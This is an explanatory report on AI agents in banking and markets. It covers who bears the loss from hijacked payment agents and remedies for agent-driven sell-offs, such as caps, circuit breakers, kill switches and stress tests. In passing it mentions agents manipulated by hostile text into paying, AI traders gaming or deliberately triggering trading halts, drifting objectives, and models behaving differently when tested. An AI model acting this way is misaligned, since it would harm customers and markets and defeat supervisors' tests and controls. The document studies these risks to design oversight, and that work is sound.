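American banks have tried to settle liability through their terms. Since 24 November 2026, Wells Fargo may treat requests from a customer's AI tool as the customer's own, according to its *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this includes payments by an agent that hostile text has manipulated. Customers must also keep proof of when they withdrew an agent's permission. Citi's new terms make customers responsible even for losses from a hacked agent, according to *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

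These terms may protect banks less than they appear to. Consumers can't sign away their rights under the 1978 act, and Wells Fargo's terms apply "subject to applicable law or regulation". If a court decides that a hacked agent's transfer was unauthorised, the bank will have to refund it regardless of its terms. But many customers will read the terms and never ask for a refund. California is examining whether banks are shifting these losses to customers unfairly, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Businesses have less protection, because Regulation E doesn't cover their accounts.

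The customer can also try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Goodwin regards this as the main unsettled question, and the answer will depend heavily on the contract. If the developer charges £10 a month and limits its liability to a year's fees, it owes at most £120 of the lost £900. The customer usually has no contract with the model's supplier. A new EU directive makes developers strictly liable for defective software sold from 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it doesn't cover a payment to the wrong account.

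Few court decisions address who is liable when an agent acts for someone. In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot described a refund policy that didn't exist. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The decision suggests that a company can't blame its own software for misleading a customer, but it doesn't settle who pays when the customer supplies the software. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents' transactions to lead to lawsuits that test existing consumer law.

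### Thousands of disputes on the same day

Unclear liability makes shared failures more likely and harder to clean up. If a bank, a developer and a model supplier each expect to pay only a third of any loss, each will spend too little on safeguards. If the terms shift the whole loss to customers, the companies have even less reason to spend, and customers can't repair the software.

Suppose a faulty update then makes 200,000 American agents each send $300 to the wrong payee, $60 million in total. When a customer reports an unauthorised transfer, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. If one large bank holds all the accounts and has 500 investigators who each need an hour per case, it will take 57 working days and miss both deadlines. It will also have to advance the money before it knows whether it owes any.

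Good records would make the bank's investigation much shorter. If the bank can see that all the payments came from the same version of the same agent, it can investigate the fault once and apply the result to every affected customer. Without those records, it has to check each of the 200,000 payments separately to work out whether the customer wanted it.

Insurance has a similar problem because it works best when losses are unrelated. If once in a hundred years a shared fault costs all 200,000 customers $300 each, claims average $600,000 a year, but the insurer has to pay $60 million at once.

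In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI from some business policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI supplier that caused thousands of losses at once. If insurers exclude such mistakes, firms will be insured against isolated errors but not against the failures that matter most to the wider system.

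### When every agent needs the same identity service

To check mandates, banks and shops need to be able to find out which keys belong to which agents. A common register would be cheaper than thousands of separate arrangements, and it would let a bank cut off a dangerous agent everywhere at once. But the banks would all depend on it, and if it failed, they would have to either refuse every agent's payments or accept them unchecked.

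Banks can reduce this risk by keeping copies of the keys, and registers can reduce it by issuing credentials that stay valid for a set period. If a credential lasts 24 hours, agents can keep working through a short outage, but a bank may accept a hijacked agent for up to a day after the register withdraws its credential. Banks could accept these credentials for small payments and require a fresh check for large ones.

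An attack on the register would be worse than an outage. In 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for the identity of websites, and issued themselves hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, the Dutch government had to rush to replace the ones on its own websites, and the company went bankrupt within weeks. Someone who broke into a register of agents could pass off hostile software as an approved agent at every bank that relied on the register. Requiring the user's signature as well would limit the damage, as long as a different company held the users' keys.

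### Whether developers should pay regardless of fault

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if nobody can prove that it was careless. Better Markets expects courts to move close to this standard for firms that deploy agents, especially after a major failure. It supports joint liability, which would let a customer claim from any of the companies involved, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves.

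This would deal with two of the problems above. A customer wouldn't have to explain why a model made a particular choice, which even its developer may not be able to do. And a company that bears the whole loss has reason to buy any safeguard that costs less than the losses it prevents.

Strict liability for developers would need limits. A developer can't reasonably pay for every purchase a user regrets, so the rule works better for payments outside the agent's mandate than for a flight the user didn't like. Users also need a reason to be careful, and having them pay a small fixed amount towards each loss could provide one. Strict liability also can't make a company pay money it doesn't have. A start-up with £2 million may be careful about losses up to that amount, but it has little more reason to prevent a £60 million loss than a £3 million one, because either would bankrupt it.

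The most serious objection is that only large companies could carry the liability. If insurance costs £1 million a year, a developer with 10,000 users has to charge each one £100 a year to cover it, while a developer with 10 million users has to charge only 10p. Small developers might close, and their users would move to the large ones.

That could increase systemic risk even if every surviving agent became safer. If damage grows with the square of the number of users affected, as in earlier examples, a single developer that replaced ten equal ones would do less harm only if it failed less than a tenth as often as each of them.

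The law could link the required insurance to the amount of money an agent can move. If 10,000 users each let an agent spend at most £100 a day, the developer can't lose more than £1 million of their money in a day, and needs far less cover than a company whose agents can empty accounts. British and EU law similarly requires companies that start payments from other people's bank accounts to have insurance or a comparable guarantee, with a minimum that depends partly on the size of their business.

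The objection also assumes that small developers do better under the present arrangements, which is doubtful. JPMorgan won't let outside agents operate in its systems until its protective tools are ready. According to Beliūnas, large banks are building their own agents and negotiating over paid access for outside agents. A small developer has little to offer in such negotiations. Clear liability and compulsory insurance might at least let it show a bank that it can pay for its mistakes.

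Clear rules could also lead more people to use agents. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 act with giving Americans the confidence to move much of their spending to electronic payments. In Worldpay's survey, 45% of consumers were ready to let an agent complete a purchase, and half said fraud protection would make them trust it more. Better protection for each user may therefore lead people to delegate more, and to larger losses when safeguards miss a fault that many agents share.

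American policymakers disagree about whether to act now. According to Chargeflow, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September 2026 that it wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. That month, state attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal banking agencies, which had left agents out of their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*). Like Ferguson, the Consumer Bankers Association hasn't called for immediate regulation, although its members would be among the first to receive disputed claims.

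## Slowing, varying and stopping automated action in markets

Liability rules can return money to a customer after a wrong payment, but they do little in a sell-off. Every agent may have done what its owner authorised, so a remedy for sell-offs has to change how agents trade.

### Four places to intervene

Suppose a million agents manage their owners' shares, and each follows a volatility target like the one described earlier. A regulator, or a platform that runs agents for many clients, could intervene at four points.

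| Remedy | What it acts on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | The opinions behind the trades | Agents get their opinions from ten model providers instead of one |
| Varied rule settings | The point at which each agent's risk rule triggers a sale | Some agents start selling at a volatility of 1.1%, others at 1.5% |
| Slower execution | The time an agent takes to complete a sale | An agent with £10,000 of shares to sell sells £2,000 a day for five days |
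| Limits and stops | The orders that reach the market | An exchange pauses trading, or a limit holds back agents' orders |

One form of stop is the market-wide circuit breaker, which pauses trading for everyone once prices have fallen by a set amount. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close normally stops share trading for 15 minutes. A 13% fall brings another pause, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The pauses give people time to find out what has happened and buyers time to raise money. American exchanges introduced the first version after the 1987 crash, and the current one halted trading on four days in March 2020.

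A cap on agents' daily trading leaves people free to trade. The cap Kohli tested applies once agents' combined net orders exceed 20% of a normal day's volume, and it limits them to 10% for that day. Agents with shares left to sell have to try again the next day. Because the cap responds to agents' orders rather than to prices, it can act before the market has fallen far. But someone has to divide the 10% among the agents, who have a reason to hurry if the quickest get it, or to ask for more than they need if it is divided in proportion to their orders.

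A kill switch immediately stops chosen agents, regardless of price movements. British and EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately. Such a switch might have spared Knight Capital much of its loss in 2012. A market-wide kill switch for AI agents would have to work at many firms and exchanges simultaneously, and someone would have to decide which agents to include.

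### Results of the paired tests

Kohli tested these remedies in the simulated share market described earlier, with agents managing 5% of the market. Each test ran the same five years twice, with identical clients, opinions and outside shocks, and changed only the remedy, so the remedy caused any difference between the two runs. Kohli repeated the tests of different models and of random noise six times and the others in the table 18 times.

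| Remedy | Change in extreme market-wide selling | 95% confidence interval | Change in clients' welfare, in basis points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | About 0% | −5% to +5% | +3 ± 22 |
| Strong random noise in agents' opinions | +12% | +8% to +16% | −226 ± 26 |
| Execution over five days | −24% | −30% to −18% | +40 ± 13 |
| Cap on agents' trading | −35% | −39% to −31% | 0 ± 21 |
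| Varied rule settings | −52% | −58% to −46% | −2 ± 28 |
| Slower execution, varied settings and the cap together | −63% | −67% to −59% | +36 ± 34 |

"Extreme selling" is the worst-case measure described earlier. If it starts at 195 basis points, a 63% cut leaves about 72. The welfare column shows clients' returns adjusted for trading costs and risk.

Adding providers made no difference because the risk rules cause most of the market-wide selling. Adding random noise, which was meant to make agents less alike, mainly made them trade more. The strongest noise raised turnover from about once a year to 11 times a year, and clients paid for those trades.

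Together, the three remedies that worked remove 63% of the selling. They would remove 76% (1 − 0.76 × 0.48 × 0.65) if each removed its usual proportion of whatever selling the others left, but their effects overlap. Varied settings alone provide most of the 63% reduction, so a regulator that could impose only one remedy in this market should choose that one.

The cap works best as a backup to slower execution and varied settings. Combined with them, the version in the table restricted trading on only 0.7% of days, compared with about 15% on its own. A stricter version, which limited agents to 5% of volume once their orders passed 10%, cut extreme selling by 59% but restricted trading on more than half of all days.

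Kohli also concludes that using a variety of models reduces crowding, in which many agents buy or sell the same shares at once, but the results support this only weakly. Among agents that acted strongly on their opinions, having ten equal providers reduced crowding by 5% ± 3, while giving more weight to each client's circumstances reduced it by 15% ± 5. The better reason to want many providers is that a fault in one provider's model then reaches fewer agents.

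Rajan is more hopeful about differences between models. At Jackson Hole, he showed three chatbots' different, more elegant versions of "Mary had a little lamb" and suggested that such differences weaken coordination. But there is no single right way to rewrite a nursery rhyme, and agents that write different verses can still follow the same rule about when to sell.

### Matching the remedy to the risk rule

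The best remedy depends on why agents are selling. Kohli gave every agent the same kind of risk rule, raised their share of the market to 10%, and tested two remedies separately.

| Rule that every agent follows | Varied settings | Execution over five days |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fewer shares when volatility rises | −65% ± 20 | −19% ± 14 |
| Halve exposure to shares after a 15% loss | −8% ± 12 | −34% ± 17 |

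Volatility rules make agents sell together because the agents all measure the same market. Suppose measured volatility rises from 1.0% to 1.5% over five days, by 0.1 points a day. If every agent sells at 1.2%, they all sell on the second day. If their triggers are spread evenly from 1.1% to 1.5%, a fifth of them sell each day, and those with the highest triggers don't sell if volatility falls before reaching their level.

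Platforms can also vary how quickly different agents discount older data. In the earlier example, an agent that gave the latest day a weight of 6% raised its volatility estimate from 1% to 1.22% after a 3% fall. With a weight of 3%, its estimate would have been 1.11%, and with 12%, 1.40%. If three agents with these weights all sell when their estimates reach 1.2%, the one with the 3% weight keeps its shares that day.

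Loss rules already trigger at different points in a market fall, because clients hold different proportions of their money in shares. A client with 90% in shares loses 15% of their money when the market falls by about 17%, but a client with 30% in shares loses that much only when the market halves. However, each loss rule sells a lot of shares at once. Selling in stages gives buyers time to absorb the shares, so prices fall less and fewer other clients reach their own loss limits.

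Kohli's mathematics had predicted the opposite, that slower selling would help greatly with volatility rules but not with loss rules. Measures of volatility use squared price moves, so if agents' sales lower prices by 5%, a single fall adds 25 to the total, while five falls of 1% add only 5. Loss rules depend on the total fall, which is 5% either way.

The prediction failed for two reasons. Most of the volatility that triggered sales came from outside shocks, whose size doesn't depend on how quickly agents sell. Slower selling also reduces the total fall, because part of each sale's effect on the price fades before the next sale. If 5% of the effect fades each day, spreading sales over five days makes the maximum fall about 10% smaller, even before counting the sales that the smaller fall prevents.

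The result for volatility rules is clear. The intervals for loss rules overlap slightly, so the advantage of slower execution there is less certain.

### Whether the remedies would work in a live market

The combined remedy still cut extreme selling by 59–70% when Kohli ran the simulation under 14 different assumptions about prices, clients and trading. When buyers withdrew especially sharply in bad times, one of three simulated markets collapsed without the remedy, and none did with it. The remedy also roughly halved the fall after a false report reached every provider's agents, from 122 basis points to 64.

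Other results are less certain. In a replay of the 2020 crash with agents managing 10% of the market, the combination cut the extra fall from 858 basis points to 252, but with a margin of error of 263. The claim that clients pay no measurable cost is also weaker than it sounds, because some of the tests could hardly have detected one. When every agent had a risk rule, the estimated effect on clients was a loss of about 1% a year, with an interval from a 3% loss to a 0.9% gain.

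A greater doubt is that the simulation includes no traders who would exploit the remedies. Slower execution creates a backlog of sales that other traders can predict and sell ahead of, as they did with portfolio insurers in 1987. Announcing that the sales came from a formula might bring in buyers, as Gennotte and Leland's account suggests, but it would also show predatory traders how much selling remained.

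Platforms may also have little reason to adopt the remedies voluntarily. A platform that slows its agents during a crash gets worse prices than a competitor that doesn't, and most of the benefit goes to other investors. The same conflict can arise between clients of one platform. If two people with the same tolerance for risk get different triggers, one will sell later than the other and may lose more. Kohli argues that each client still has a risk limit and that supervisors should treat the settings of such rules as a financial stability matter. Even if that is right, a platform would still have to explain to the client who sold last why their trigger was different.

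### A warning measure

A supervisor also needs to know when agents' trading has become large enough to require such rules. Kohli proposes an index built from three things a supervisor could observe: total trading by agents, public share prices and the effect of large orders on those prices.

index = 10,000 × *Y* × *σ* × √*v* / (1 − *k*)

Here *v* is the typical size of agents' net daily trading as a fraction of normal volume, *σ* is the market's daily volatility, and *Y* measures how strongly orders move prices. The loop gain, *k*, comes from estimates of how far prices move when agents trade and how much agents trade after prices move.

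The index is 10,000 × 0.012 × 0.2 = 24 if *Y* is 1, volatility is 1.2%, agents' net trading is typically 4% of normal volume and the loop gain is negligible. If agents' net trading quadruples to 16% of volume, the index doubles to 48. In Kohli's simulated economies, extreme selling roughly doubled when the index doubled.

Kohli fitted the forecast on 160 of the 240 simulated economies mentioned earlier and tested it on the other 80, where its R-squared was 0.56. An R-squared of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. Provider concentration scored −0.01. Agents' trading alone scored 0.35, and the index improved on that by combining it with volatility and price impact.

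The index is better at ranking markets by risk than at predicting losses. Its forecasts missed by an average of 39 basis points, compared with a typical actual value of 87. The test also overstates the index's accuracy, because the 80 economies came from the same program as the other 160 and followed the same square-root law that is built into the formula. The index uses two and a half years of data to estimate how bad the worst weeks of the next two and a half years will be, so it can't warn of an imminent crash.

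### Adding up trades without revealing them

No single firm can calculate the index, because each sees only its own clients' trades, and firms are unlikely to want to show those trades to competitors. But the index needs only totals, which firms can calculate together using secure aggregation, a method that keeps each firm's figures hidden from the others.

Suppose agents on one platform sell a net £40 million, agents on a second buy a net £10 million, and agents on a third sell a net £25 million. Each pair of platforms agrees on a secret random number, which one platform adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own.

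| Platform | Net trade (£ million) | Secret numbers | Figure it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −40 | +70 and −15 | 15 |
| B | +10 | −70 and +32 | −28 |
| C | −25 | +15 and −32 | −42 |
| Total | −55 | 0 | −55 |

The supervisor gets the right total, a net sale of £55 million, from three figures that are meaningless on their own. But with only three platforms, two could pool their figures and subtract their trades from the published total to work out the third's. The method therefore protects firms better when many take part.

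A total can still reveal a client whose trade is very large. Kohli would therefore limit each client's weight in the measure of how similar agents' trades are, and add random noise to the published totals (differential privacy). Noise large enough to hide one person is tiny compared with the combined sales of a million people. With 10 million clients, a cap that used noisy totals cut extreme selling by 41%, the same as a cap that used exact totals in the same runs. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the cap that used noisy totals cut extreme selling by only 24%, and the noise triggered it on an extra 23% of days.

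A regulator would have to define which orders count as coming from agents, require every platform to report them, and check some of the reports, because the mathematics doesn't ensure that firms report honestly.

### Breeden's case for guardrails

In her speech *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), given at a European Central Bank forum in Portugal on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England raised the idea of a market-wide stop. She said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If agents responded similarly to the same triggers, they could make price swings worse in a crisis, especially if their objectives had drifted from the original ones.

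Breeden concluded that authorities now have to ask both whether each firm uses its models well and whether the system can "observe and contain" what agents do. One possibility was guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches", which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Another was to build public goals, such as financial stability, into agents' objectives. But such an agent might hold on to shares its client wanted to sell, which would give clients a reason to choose a different agent.

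The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) points out that Breeden's speech listed guardrails among the questions that simulations could explore and proposed no specific rules. The speech was still a change of position, after what Seers (2026) describes as years of insistence that existing rules were enough. Parliament had also been pressing the Bank. Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, said in January that she didn't believe the finance sector was prepared for a major AI incident, according to Computer Weekly.

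The speech's best argument for guardrails is that nobody can realistically approve every action an agent takes. If people can't check trades one by one, they need some way to stop many at once.

Deciding what should trigger the stop is harder. Breeden spoke of faulty models, but in Kohli's main tests the agents worked as intended and still sold together, so a switch triggered only by faults would never have operated. A price trigger could also miss the problem, because the extreme selling in those tests lowered the market by about 2% over five days, far less than the 7% fall in one day that halts American trading. Kohli considers circuit breakers necessary but notes that they act late.

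### How a stop can backfire

Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes. But he calls the kill switch partly an illusion, and expects AI traders to try to exploit any rule for halting trading.

Selling can speed up as a trading halt approaches, which economists call the magnet effect. If the market is down 6% and trading will halt at 7%, a fund that has to raise cash today can't risk being locked in, so it sells immediately and brings the halt closer. Brunnermeier thinks AI traders could make this effect stronger. They could also trigger halts on purpose to shut out competitors, or position themselves for the auction that sets prices when trading resumes.

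Real trading halts have had mixed results. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended it that evening. Many observers blamed the magnet effect, since investors who returned after the first pause knew that a further 2% fall would stop them from selling. American thresholds are further apart. A group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the American halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm, but neither the Chinese nor the American halts show how AI agents would behave.

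Trading can also move to a market that the halt doesn't cover. If shares are halted but futures on those shares are not, agents can sell the futures, and the price continues to fall there. American futures exchanges pause along with the stock market for this reason. If a stop applied only to AI agents, a person could still place the orders that an agent recommended.

A kill switch is a particular problem when it interrupts a hedge. Suppose an agent at a dealer has bought £10 million of shares from customers and is selling £10 million of futures so that a market fall won't cost the dealer anything. If the switch stops the agent halfway through the sale, the dealer is exposed on £5 million, and a 5% fall costs it £250,000. Brunnermeier warns that interrupted hedges could lead to a cascade of margin calls, in which lenders demand more collateral and borrowers sell assets to provide it.

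Something similar happened without a kill switch on 24 August 2015, when automatic rules paused trading in American shares and funds almost 1,300 times. When shares held by a fund stopped trading, dealers couldn't reliably value the fund or hedge their positions in it, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth.

A less restrictive switch could let agents reduce their positions but not add to them. The dealer's agent could then finish its hedge. But in a sell-off driven by risk rules, the harmful orders are the ones that reduce positions. The switch would allow these orders and could block agents that wanted to buy.

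Brunnermeier's most serious objection to an off switch for the agents is that nobody might dare to use it. Algorithms already supply most of the standing offers to buy and sell, and human traders couldn't replace them at short notice, just as cash couldn't replace electronic payments. If everyone knows that switching off the agents would cause a collapse, the threat isn't very credible.

### Separate markets with a human fallback

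Brunnermeier proposes making a kill switch usable by running two markets for the same assets, one for slow, simple orders from people and the other for fast trading dominated by AI. If the AI market malfunctioned, the regulator could switch it off and temporarily let essential trading move to the human market. He compares this to the watertight compartments of a ship. The human market would also keep people's trading skills from fading.

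He accepts that dividing a market makes it less efficient on ordinary days, because each half has fewer buyers and sellers. The human market also has to be big enough to serve as a fallback. If 90% of trading is normally in the AI market and half of that is essential, the human market would suddenly have to handle five and a half times its usual volume if the AI market stopped. Google's London customers ran into this problem when they all moved to the remaining zones at once.

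Separation would be hard to enforce, because people in the human market could still ask an AI what to do. They could also see prices in the other market, and if those dropped by 10%, many would probably sell too. Separation would therefore do more to protect the ability to trade than to keep prices stable.

Brunnermeier also considers requiring a person's approval for trades above a set size. This would make someone responsible for them, but an approver who can't understand a trade would be approving it blindly. He would like supervisors to have more capable AI models than the firms they oversee, so no company could release a financial AI product until the supervisor had something better. AI companies would then have to share their best models with supervisors first, and supervisors would need staff who could use them.

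He applies the same logic to central banks. AI agents would learn any hidden pattern in a central bank's actions, so he prefers simple, strict rules to finely tuned ones. If a central bank wants to stay unpredictable, he proposes that it act at random within limits it has announced. Exchanges could randomize trading halts in the same way. If a halt might come anywhere between a 6% and an 8% fall, agents couldn't time their sales to just before it, though they might start selling earlier.

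According to Saphir, central bankers at Jackson Hole found the paper useful but had more immediate concerns. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, said that papers which "frame stark alternatives" can help the discussion. Rajan argued that policy changes should wait for more experience and debate. Besides the borrowing limits mentioned earlier, he pointed to existing tools such as capital requirements and limits on firms' size. These tools have an advantage over a kill switch because they reduce forced selling in advance and require no decision during a crash.

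### Stress tests that include AI agents

Authorities could try out these remedies in a system-wide stress test before imposing them. An ordinary stress test measures whether each bank would survive a given shock, while a system-wide test also covers what happens when firms react to one another. The Bank of England ran one in 2023 and 2024 with about 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms. People, rather than AI agents, answered for the firms, and a second round let them revise their plans after learning how others would respond.

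A version with agents could work like this:

1. The authority chooses a shock, such as a sudden rise in interest rates.
2. Each firm connects copies of its real agents to a simulated market.
3. The authority combines the agents' orders and works out the new prices.
4. The agents see those prices and trade again, for as many rounds as necessary.
5. The authority repeats the test with a cap, a halt or varied settings, and compares the results.

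No authority appears to have published the results of such a test. The closest is Project Logos, the BIS simulation described earlier. According to a BIS poster, the project will also study how stress amplifies agents' reactions and whether interventions change their behaviour. It is due to produce a proof of concept and a report. However, it covers only decisions on how to divide a portfolio, and it uses experimental agents rather than those that firms use.

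Results depend heavily on the type of AI, so a test that uses one type to stand in for another can give the wrong answer. In the fund experiment described earlier, the ECB reports that language models never withdrew from a strong fund, while the simpler algorithms all did.

Brunnermeier proposes testing a different scenario, in which a widely used AI model fails, falls under an attacker's control or is suddenly withdrawn. The test would check whether banks and exchanges could switch to a competitor's model or an older version and keep critical services running. This would reveal dependence on suppliers, but it wouldn't show what happens when all the agents are working and they all sell, so authorities need both kinds of test.

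Even a well-designed test could be misleading. Breeden notes that some models behave differently in tests, so agents that behave safely in a simulated crash might not do so in a real one. Firms also update their models often, so a result from March may not apply to the agents they run in June. And because a language model can respond differently each time, one run without a crash is weak evidence of safety. If a simulated market of agents crashes in one run out of 100, an authority needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.
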